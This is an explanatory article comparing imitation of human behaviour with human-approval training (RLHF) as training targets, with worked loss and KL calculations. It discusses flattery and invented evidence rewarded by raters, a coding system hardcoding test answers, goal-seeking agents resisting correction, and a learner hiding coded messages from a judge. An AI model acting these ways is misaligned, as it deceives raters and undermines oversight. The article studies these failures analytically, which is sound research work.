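# Imitating human behaviour versus maximising human approval as training targets for AI agents

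## The two training targets and where the comparison began

Developers can train an AI system to produce what a human would have produced in its place, which makes imitation the target. They can also train it to produce what a human would rate highly, which makes approval the target. The two targets lead to similar answers on many requests. Since about 2014, AI safety researchers have argued over which failures come with each target and which would be safer to rely on as systems grow more capable. Today's chat assistants get some training of both kinds.

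Suppose someone gives an assistant two versions of the opening paragraph of a job application, the original and a rewrite, and asks whether the rewrite is better. An assistant that answers by prediction gives the sort of reply a person would have written. If sixty out of a hundred people would prefer the rewrite, thirty would prefer the original, and ten would start talking about their own troubles with job hunting, a faithful predictor gives each kind of reply about that often, including the first-person stories about job hunting.

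These proportions don't matter for an assistant trained to get the highest rating. Its training favours whichever reply the rater would score best, whether that is a careful comparison of the two paragraphs or warm praise for the rewrite.

### The basic terms

Each of these assistants chooses its next output according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output. In the example, the predictor's policy gives a total probability of 60 per cent to replies that prefer the rewrite. Training changes the policy, and the training target determines which changes count as improvements.

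Sequence prediction means training a model to give high probability to the next piece of a recorded text or action sequence. At each point in a text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the developers adjust it to raise the probability of what actually came next. Training this way on a very large body of text produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, with no training as an assistant. A base model that receives the question about the job application may answer it, but it may equally continue with a second question from the same applicant, since people write that too.

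Supervised fine-tuning continues prediction training on chosen example answers, usually written by people. Because only the examples change, a fine-tuned model is still an imitator, a system that acts by sampling from its prediction of what a human would do. It now imitates a much narrower group, people who were trying to write good answers.

Training for approval needs a different kind of data, namely people's ratings of outputs or their preferences between two outputs. People cannot rate every output that a long training run generates, so developers collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. These predictions serve as scores for reinforcement learning, in which the system tries outputs and those with higher scores become more probable. When the scores come from a model trained on human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning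 from human feedback (RLHF).

Both approaches therefore rely on prediction, imitation on predicting what a person would write and RLHF on predicting how a person would judge what the system has written. This overlap is one reason people have found it hard to say how much the two targets differ.

### Christiano's copycat and his approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped develop RLHF, compared the two targets in a series of essays from about 2014 to 2016. Language models were poor at conversation then, and he was thinking about agents in general, including robots.

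In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls the imitating design a "copycat". In each situation it predicts its user's next action and then takes that action itself. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." A copycat will not try to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and the reason is easy to understand and doesn't depend on any delicate theory of human values.

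Christiano considers some obvious objections and thinks they can be met. One is that it is unclear what it means for a person to be in a machine's situation. He would have the user operate the machine by remote control, so that the user's outputs have exactly the same format as the machine's. The user may see things that the machine cannot, but that only makes the user harder to predict. The user may also be bad at the task, so he suggests that the machine imitate a person who already has an AI helper. One system handles basic motions while a person combines them, and the record of that joint work trains the next system. He still judges the copycat seriously flawed, because a machine often cannot match what the human does, and it is then unclear what the best imitation would be.

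Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes the alternative through a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't need to rate the actions himself. This is a more demanding notion of approval than the one in most RLHF, where the ratings come from real people who may have spent a few minutes on each. Evidence that people rate carelessly therefore applies directly to RLHF, but it applies to Christiano's design only to the extent that Arthur bases his estimates on careless ratings.

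Christiano sought an alternative to an agent that pursues a goal in the world. Taylor et al. (2016), following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out the standard worry about such agents. The objective that designers write down may fail to match human values, which are very hard to specify. A sufficiently capable system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources whatever its task, because both help it to succeed. A machine with both problems would have a slightly wrong goal and good reasons to resist correction.

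The copycat and the approval-directed agent both avoid that combination, at least in theory, because neither has a goal for how the world should end up. At each step, the copycat's action depends on what the user would do now, and Arthur's depends on how Hugh would rate it. Christiano expected errors in such a design to show up as poor work that people would notice and fix, whereas a system with a misspecified goal has a motive to conceal the problem.

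These arguments were about machines nobody had built, and Christiano acknowledged a gap in them. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might need to pursue goals internally, for instance by choosing calculations because they lead to better predictions. *Approval directed agents* proposes that Arthur also choose these internal steps based on Hugh's approval, but still lists the problem among its biggest open concerns.

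### How much of machine learning already imitates people

In the mid-2010s, only a small minority of researchers described their work as imitation learning. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that the practice was more common than the term. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy human translators, and speech transcription systems copy human transcribers. The exceptions he named were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which optimise an externally defined score.

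He conceded that imitation isn't necessarily a useful way to think about an image labeller, but his point was about control. He thought that if such methods ran into trouble as they grew, they would probably stop working well enough and be replaced or augmented, rather than become dangerous. His prediction about augmentation fits later practice quite well, since text prediction achieved a great deal before developers added training on ratings to it. His prediction about danger is much harder to check and is still disputed.

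A system's training method does not reveal its target. Reinforcement learning, for example, can train a system to imitate, as well as to seek approval or pursue a goal in the world. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. One component learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. A reinforcement learner then searches for a policy whose behaviour this component classifies as the expert's, and the two steps repeat. Although the method uses a reward function and a reinforcement learner, its target is imitation. The learner can never outperform the expert, and it reproduces every quirk of the expert's that the component can measure.

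### Is approval a kind of imitation?

In early 2019, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed how the two designs are related. Shah was publishing a series of essays, and the one just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) drew a long thread of comments. He had given imitation learning as an example of an agent that is not goal-directed. Dai objected that people pursue goals, and that a system that has to predict a goal-seeking person in a new situation seems to need the same sort of reasoning as that person.

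Shah granted part of this but thought the source of the goal mattered. If he drops one project for another and his assistant switches with him, the assistant was following him and was never really attached to the project. He predicted that such an agent would be less inclined than a human to seek survival and resources for itself. The argument works best for a system that keeps learning from the person. Shah agreed, when pressed, that a system trained once and left alone would probably carry on with the old project.

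Dai then turned to Christiano's Arthur, who seemed to him much like a sped-up imitation of a human. He asked whether approval-direction should count as imitation learning and, if not, whether any difference mattered for safety. Shah replied that the two were very similar, and that Arthur could be treated as imitating an odd person who deliberates for a while before every action. He suspected that some differences mattered for safety but could not name one. He had considered saying that an approval-directed agent is more short-sighted, in that it cares only about the present step, but dropped the idea because an imitator can be short-sighted in the same way.

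Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "imitation learning". Dai found that the term covers a family of techniques, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from a person's conduct what reward the person seems to be after and then pursues that reward itself. A category that wide could include Arthur. Shah agreed, adding that researchers often intend the inferred reward only to reproduce the human's performance.

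Dai thought approval-direction looked much riskier than the narrower kind of imitation, in which the agent predicts the person's action and takes it. An approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest estimated approval. A hard enough search may find an action that scores well because the human would misjudge it, or because the estimate is wrong. Shah asked whether an imitator would inherit the same faults, since flawed judgement also produces flawed behaviour and predictions of behaviour can also be wrong. Dai answered that people do not search that hard. The actions that occur to them are mostly familiar ones, which they judge fairly reliably, and a system that only predicts those actions will also stay within that familiar range. Shah said he was still unsure how far his own claims extended across the different kinds of imitation, and neither man had experimental evidence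 to support his position.

Another commenter in the thread put the difference more simply: approval-direction allows for creative actions that the operator would approve of but would never have thought of. This difference remains whatever the two approaches are called, as long as imitation has its narrow sense. In the job application, suppose the best reply is to open with a qualification that the applicant has buried in the last line. Perhaps none of the hundred people would have spotted this, though all of them would rate the suggestion highly once they saw it. Prediction training gives such a reply almost no probability, while training on ratings raises its probability if the system ever produces it. Dai's worry also concerns replies that people would rate highly but not write, in this case because the reply flatters or misleads the rater in a way no honest person would.

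Approval can extend to actions the overseer would not have thought of, but it becomes unreliable when the overseer can't understand them well enough to tell whether they are good. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a later essay, illustrates this with an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms that mean nothing to its human supervisor. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for training stronger systems with the help of weaker ones.) A learned copy of the supervisor's judgement can't help evaluate the plan, and the essay mostly rejects the remedies that Christiano proposed in the 2010s.

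### Outcome reward

Developers can also train a system on outcome reward, a score for the result of a whole task, such as whether a program passes its tests. The score does not depend on whether anyone liked the output or would have written anything similar. For the job application, the outcome might be whether the applicant gets an interview. *Against mimicry* already separates maximising outcomes from maximising a rater's score for actions. The game-playing programs of the time trained on outcomes, such as whether they won. Developers now widely use outcome reward to train language models in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer.

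Keeping this target separate matters for assigning blame. Suppose a coding system learns to pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the program. It has exploited a score for results. No rater preferred that program, and the system need not have copied the trick from anybody, so the failure is poor evidence against either approval or imitation. The distinction is less clear when a rater runs the code and rates it higher because the tests passed, which makes the result part of the approval signal. It is even less clear in a finished assistant trained on all these targets in turn. Identifying which target produced a bad habit in such a system usually requires comparing models from before and after a given stage of training.

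With outcome reward set aside, the comparison comes down to a handful of claims:

- A system that imitates people will not do what those people would not do, and this stays true when it is very capable or cannot quite match them.
- Training on ratings yields outputs that look better to the rater than they are, and more so the harder the system searches for a high score.
- An agent that chooses each action by its overseer's judgement of that action avoids the dangers of an agent with a goal of its own.
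- A predictor of human text repeats human mistakes and, because people write about their own lives, makes up plausible details about a life it has never had.
- Some combination of the two targets does better than either one alone.

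## What training by prediction rewards

Whether a system trained to imitate people does only what people do depends first on how its training scores it. In sequence prediction, the score depends only on how much probability the model gave to what a person actually wrote, regardless of the quality of the writing.

### One training step

Suppose the training data include a reply to a business plan that begins "Your plan has one serious flaw". The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose it assigns 50 per cent to "problem", 25 per cent to "flaw", and the rest to thousands of other words. The log loss at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded word, "flaw", which is 0.25, so the loss is about 1.39 nats. If the model had assigned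 "flaw" 90 per cent, the loss would have been about 0.11, and if it had assigned zero, the loss would have been infinite.

The training program then calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, would alter the loss. It shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. "Flaw" becomes more probable in that context, and most of that added probability is taken from "problem". The step doesn't depend on whether the plan had a flaw or whether its owner was glad to hear about it.

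The program calculates this loss at every position in the text and adds up the results. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total equals the log loss on the whole reply. We can therefore ask what this training rewards at the level of complete replies.

### Why the whole range of behaviour is the target

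For a given prompt, let p(y) be the share of people who would give reply y, and q(y) the probability that the model assigns to it. Over many recorded replies, the average loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where the sum runs over all possible replies. H(p), the entropy of the human replies, measures how much people vary, and no change to the model can affect it. KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply exactly as often as people do.

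In an invented case, people judge a weak business plan. Sixty per cent criticise it honestly, 30 per cent flatter its owner, and 10 per cent invent evidence in its favour. One model gives these replies in the same proportions. Another gives honest criticism 98 per cent of the time and each of the other two replies 1 per cent of the time.

| Recorded reply | Share of people | Loss of the matching model (nats) | Loss of the more honest model (nats) |
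|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 60% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Flattery | 30% | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| Invented evidence | 10% | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 1.85 |

The more honest model's loss is half a nat lower than the other's when the recorded reply is honest, but more than three nats higher when it is flattery. Prediction training would therefore push it back towards giving honest replies 60 per cent of the time. Training penalises any departure from the human shares, whether towards honesty or flattery. A model that flattered 98 per cent of the time would do worse than either of these models, with an average loss of 3.23.

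Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* by training Qwen and Llama models on human answers from Reddit and StackExchange. In some runs they weighted all answers to a question equally, and in others they gave more weight to the answers that readers had voted up. The extra weight lowered the probability that the models assigned to unseen human answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also lowered it, and randomly shuffling the same weights lowered it at least as much.

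The loss acts on tokens, however, and people can word each kind of answer in thousands of ways, so a model trained this way may not get the proportions of each kind right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each of a set of factual questions and grouped them by meaning. For base models, the share of samples that agreed on an answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right. They argue that if a model gave 70 per cent of its samples to answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of those answers slightly less likely, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This requires the model to be able to predict roughly which answer it will give before it starts writing. The match broke down when base models reasoned at length first, and in models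 trained further as assistants. Since these questions had correct answers, the result is only indirect evidence about conduct such as flattery.

Comparisons with human choices are more direct. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its assistant version, on how well their probabilities matched 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The assistant versions did better in one-shot games and choices between lotteries, perhaps because people there behave more as textbooks recommend. *SimBench* (2025) found a similar split in survey-style data, with base models more accurate on questions that divide people and assistants more accurate where people agree. Both results fit the formula fairly well, but most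 assistants have been both fine-tuned on chosen answers and trained on preferences, so neither result shows which kind of training narrowed the range.

The narrowing of responses is large in some tests. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the standard deviation of responses from leading general-purpose models was only 0.53 to 0.70 times that of human responses, compared with 0.93 times for Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour.

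### Which humans the model predicts

The 60 per cent in the business-plan example is an average over everyone who might reply. Suppose half of the recorded replies come from a forum for investors, where 90 per cent criticise honestly, 5 per cent flatter and 5 per cent invent evidence. The other half come from friends, whose shares are 30, 55 and 15 per cent. Together they give the original 60, 30 and 10. If the prompt makes it 90 per cent likely that the reply comes from the investors' forum, the best prediction becomes 84 per cent honest criticism, 10 per cent flattery and 6 per cent invention, without any change to the model or its training target.

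*Steerable by Design* (2026) writes this as a sum over possible sources f:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

A prompt works partly by changing the last factor, the model's estimate of where the text comes from. In the paper's example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, a few Reddit-style sentences can be enough to make the model predict Reddit text. Anyone who writes a prompt, including a user with bad intentions, therefore has a good deal of control over which people the model imitates.

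Developers can label training documents with their source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with their web addresses attached. Putting "wikipedia.org" before a prompt reduced harmful output, and putting "factquizmaster.com", an address the researchers made up, improved performance on common-knowledge questions. The second result suggests that a model can respond to a description of a source that was not in its training data.

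Selecting the data has a stronger effect because it changes p. If developers keep only the honest replies to the business plan, the model that criticises honestly 98 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.02, and the one that does so 60 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.51. Supervised fine-tuning works this way. People choose the examples using their own judgement, but the model still learns the chosen writers' mistakes.

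Training can also use judgements of quality without discarding any text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled training text according to scores from a reward model and trained language models to predict the text given its label. Asking for text with the good label cut undesirable content by up to a factor of ten. The models were still minimising a prediction loss, and the scores served only as information about what kind of text to predict, although the paper presents the result as a reason to move beyond imitation.

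### Compounding error

During the training step described above, the first five words came from a person. When the model writes its own reply, it continues from words it chose itself, and one odd choice can leave it continuing a passage unlike any in human text. A robot that imitates a driver has the same problem when it drifts towards the edge of the road. Its training data may include thousands of hours of driving in the middle of the lane but no examples of how to get back there.

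The classic analysis is Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations its expert met. Ross and Bagnell showed that the number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, because after a first mistake the imitator may leave those situations and err at every remaining step. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the bound allows 10 mistakes, whereas a constant error rate of ε would give 0.1.

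More recordings of the expert may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human driver. Training on more of the driver's laps did not improve the program's driving, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed a recovery from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings did not show how to get free.

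Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator first trains on a record of the expert performing the task. Then the imitator performs the task, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. The imitator retrains on these corrections and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds, with about a lap of data in each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

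DAgger replaces the T²ε bound with one that grows as uTε, where ε now measures error in the situations the learner reaches. The factor u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to correct, as when a driver can steer back to the middle of the road. When a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows as T²ε again.

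Later theory suggests that the original bound is not inherent to imitation. The standard derivation counts wrong actions, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners trained with log loss, which scores the probability of the whole sequence. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward at stake stays fixed, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the task. When every step carries its own reward and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows only in proportion to length. They also found that, without further assumptions, DAgger-style corrections cannot improve on these guarantees, although they expect such corrections to help in practice.

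The assumption that the learner can represent the expert matters a great deal here, and it is doubtful for a model of everything people write. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They showed that even when the learner could represent a good approximation of the expert, ordinary log-loss training could produce a much worse one, and the gap could grow with the length of the text. They also proved that no training objective made up of separate losses for each token can avoid this growth in general. A different statistical method can avoid it in principle, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

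Language models show something like compounding error. In experiments on long, simple tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in context improved performance considerably, but asking models to check their work did not fix the problem. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before answering removed it. The formula for sources suggests one possible cause. A text full of mistakes is evidence of a careless writer, so a good prediction of what comes next will contain more mistakes.

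Developers now apply the idea behind DAgger to language models through on-policy distillation. The model in training, the student, writes text, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, scores it token by token. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains that the student therefore gets feedback on text it actually produces. When the teacher is another model, the student comes closer to human behaviour only if the teacher is already close to it.

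This transfer from robots to language models isn't straightforward. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that DAgger trusts its expert at every step, whereas teacher models make mistakes and many actions prove right or wrong only later. Drifting into unfamiliar situations also doesn't explain all the failures. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher took over from the late-task states where it disagreed most with an untrained student. It could still finish the task from many of them, so unfamiliarity alone did not cause its poor guidance there.

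### Learning to fool a judge

Adversarial imitation replaces the log loss with a judge that is trained to tell the learner's behaviour from a human's, while the learner is trained to fool it. This is similar to Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method. Ho and Ermon (2016) developed the approach for control tasks in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and reported large gains over comparable methods. Because the learner acts for itself throughout training, it also practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

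With a perfect judge, adversarial training has the same optimum as log loss, which is to match the human distribution. The two differ in how heavily they penalise a learner that falls short of it. Suppose a model never invents evidence for the business plan but otherwise keeps people's proportions of criticism and flattery. Its log loss is infinite, because it gives no probability to something that one person in ten does. Yet a judge that sees single replies, half of them human, could identify the source only 55 per cent of the time. Adversarial training thus penalises a model only slightly for dropping rare behaviour. That is welcome when the behaviour is fabrication, but the penalty is just as small when the model drops a rare good idea.

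Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the methods on safety. A judge can catch a learner that fails Sudoku puzzles people always solve, because it can check the grid. But a learner that produces pictures might hide coded messages in them, and a judge that couldn't detect the code would pass them as human. Log loss avoids this problem because it scores the probability the learner gives to the human's answer, and any probability given to coded pictures leaves less for the ordinary ones that people make.

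Log loss also has weaknesses, according to Arbital. It requires the model to assign a probability to the human's answer, which may not be feasible even when the model can produce a similar answer. It is also hard to tell from the loss alone whether a model is doing badly. We can tell that an average of 0.90 nats is perfect in the business-plan example only because we know the human shares. For real text, nobody knows H(p), the lowest loss any model could reach.

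### Predicting text and writing it

Fooling a judge can also take less skill than predicting. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a long-standing writer on AI risk, relied partly on this point to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can become only as capable as the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a web page listing products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. A person can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a machine could fool a judge in the same way. A predictor sees the product first and has to give high probability to the correct factors, but there is no known practical method for finding them when the numbers are large. Ordinary text contains less extreme versions of this problem. For example, the results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment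 turned out. The researchers could observe the result, but a predictor predicts the text better if it can work out the result in advance.

Yudkowsky also imagines a person who makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". This takes no particular skill, but a mind that could give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance beforehand would need to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. The log loss would reward that knowledge, since the loss on the word would be 1.6 nats, compared with nearly 11 for a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 words. Yudkowsky claims only that the training of the models of 2023 continues to reward improvement beyond the human level, not that those models could make such a prediction.

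Several readers accepted that conclusion but disputed the wording. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One objection was that "being a human" is not a task with a fixed level of difficulty, and that predicting text tolerably well is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly. Another reader thought the point held for nearly any task people do imperfectly, including chess. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this weaker reading. A third complaint was that his title describes what the models are, while his argument covers only what their training rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction in its title.

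Even on the weaker reading, the skill a model uses to predict is distinct from the behaviour it produces when developers sample from its predictions. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make, and who can act out those errors without being prone to them herself. Likewise, a model might recognise exactly what is wrong with the business plan and use that knowledge to predict how a flatterer would avoid the problem. If developers sampled responses at the rates the model predicts, it would still flatter 30 per cent of the time.

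Such a system still behaves as an imitator, whatever goes on inside it. Its samples can therefore understate its abilities. A poor answer may mean that the model can do no better, or that it has correctly predicted the poor answer that the kind of person suggested by the prompt would give. Changing the prompt to suggest an expert is a partial test. If the answers improve, the model already had the skill, but if they don't, it may still have skills that no human text in its training would have displayed.

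## What training on human ratings rewards

Developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to repeat it in half of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why imitating people is not always desirable. Training on ratings lets developers favour some of the answers a model can write over others.

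### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers usually start with a fine-tuned model, sample two or more answers from it for each of many prompts, and have people pick the answer they prefer. Nathan Lambert (2025) reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later assistants.

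The reward model has to turn these choices into a number for each answer. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the scores determine how often raters prefer one answer to another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose the people rating replies to the business plan enjoy good news, so that honest criticism scores 1, flattery 2 and invented evidence 3. Raters then prefer flattery to honest criticism with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent, and invented evidence to honest criticism with probability 88 per cent. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 101, 102 and 103 would predict the same choices.

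A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a score. Developers train it with log loss on the raters' choices. With the scores above, each choice of flattery over honest criticism adds 0.31 nats to the loss, and each choice of honest criticism adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 raters pick flattery, the loss on that pair is lowest when flattery scores one point more than honest criticism.

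If 73 of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to another answer, we can't tell from the scores why the other 27 disagreed. The reward model fits the same one-point gap whether all 100 found the choice close or the 27 firmly objected to being flattered.

### Adjusting the policy

Next, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Suppose the language model gives four replies to the business plan, two honest, one flattering and one with invented evidence. They score 1, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.75. Without using any recorded human replies, a common kind of reinforcement learning then raises the probability of replies that score above the average and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference. The reply with invented evidence therefore gets the largest increase, and both honest replies become less likely.

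If this went on without limit, the model would always give the reply with the highest score. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model they started with. The policy π is then trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is the prompt, the average is over replies y that the policy itself produces, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

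Let the reference model match the human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set β to 1. Leaving the shares alone earns an average rating of 1.5 and no penalty. Always inventing evidence earns a rating of 3, but it moves the policy ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference, which leaves only 0.70. The best policy lies between these and earns 1.77. The general solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

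where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Here we multiply 0.6 by e, 0.3 by e² and 0.1 by e³, which gives 1.63, 2.22 and 2.01. Dividing each by their total, 5.86, gives new shares of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

No other shares do better, because all three replies have the same score once each reply's penalty, β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, is subtracted. Invented evidence is now 3.43 times as likely as in the reference, so its penalty is 1.23 and its score falls from 3 to 1.77. Honest criticism has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and its score rises from 1 to 1.77. Flattery also comes out at 1.77. Moving probability from one reply to another therefore gains nothing. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the standard proof for an agent's whole sequence of actions. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, so it is highest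 when the two are the same.

The table below also shows the results for a lower β, and for raters who reverse the scores and rate honest criticism highest.

| Ratings (honest, flattery, invented) | β | Honest criticism | Flattery | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
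| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Prediction training copies the reply frequencies in the first row, regardless of what anyone thinks of the replies. Training on ratings makes highly rated replies more common, whether they are good or bad. With one set of raters, invented evidence goes from the rarest reply to the most common. With the other set, training on ratings removes nearly all of the flattery and invention that an accurate predictor would have kept.

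The shift can also exaggerate the raters' opinion. In the reference model, the odds of flattery against honest criticism are 1 to 2. The raters who like good news prefer flattery by odds of 2.72 to 1. Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The new odds of flattery are 1.36 to 1 at β = 1 and 3.69 to 1 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 they are about 11,000 to 1, although 27 per cent of raters preferred the criticism.

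### The reference model as a prior

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. Here the reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) corresponds to the strength of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this interpretation. For the raters who like good news, at β = 1, exp(r/β) is e², or about 7.4, times as large for invention as for honest criticism.

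*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the KL penalty follows from treating training as an update of the original model in light of the ratings. The penalty therefore has a more basic role than a restraint added to a reward maximiser. An original model that predicts people accurately still shapes the result, because the update starts from how often people would give each reply. The update treats a high rating as evidence of quality even when the rater was fooled, and the mathematics does not show that ratings are good evidence. Whether staying close to the original model also makes a system safer is a separate question.

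### Answers nobody demonstrated

Raters may reward a reply that nobody wrote, as with the buried qualification in the job application. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of one in a thousand to a reply proposing a new pricing scheme that would repair the business plan. Raters give it a 6, while the other replies keep their ratings of 1, 2 and 3. After training, the reply's probability rises to about 6 per cent at β = 1 and to 73 per cent at β = 0.5.

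*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. Demonstrating a task requires knowing which actions lead to success, but a person who only judges the result can leave the system to find those actions, and so may be able to train it on tasks they couldn't do themselves. Leike and colleagues wanted creative solutions like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and no human would have recommended. AlphaGo's reward came from winning games, though, so the move shows what search can find but doesn't show that human raters would have recognised it as a good move.

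They also noted an exception, which is that judging a bare yes or no is about as hard as answering the question. They thought judging would again be easier if the system also had to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. This depends on whether raters can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

The reference model limits what ratings can do in practice. If it gives a reply zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the rating. Any other reply must still be sampled before it can be rated. With 64 samples for the business plan, a one-in-a-thousand reply has about a 6 per cent chance of appearing at all. The formula describes the optimal policy for a given reward, but a training run may never reach it.

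### Training on the model's own answers

Like DAgger, training on ratings uses the model's own outputs, so it covers situations that the model's own mistakes lead to.

Training on human ratings also measures distance from its target in the opposite direction from prediction training. Prediction training minimises KL(p‖q), which averages over human replies and becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to one of them. Training on ratings minimises KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own replies. This measure penalises leaving out one of the target's replies much less. A policy that drops a reply with a 10 per cent share in the target, and keeps the others in proportion, is only 0.11 nats away. The distance becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a reply that has none in the target.

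The strongest results come from training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, but it is less obvious why these extra stages help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling more answers from the policy creates no new information about what people prefer. Of the explanations they examined, the best supported was that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that score well under that rule.

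Other experiments suggest that training on a model's own answers does less damage to its existing skills. Lambert describes a navigation test by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new directions from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent. Navigation has correct moves, so the test is weak evidence about human approval. But it does suggest that differences between imitation and RLHF can reflect the source of the answers as well as the training target.

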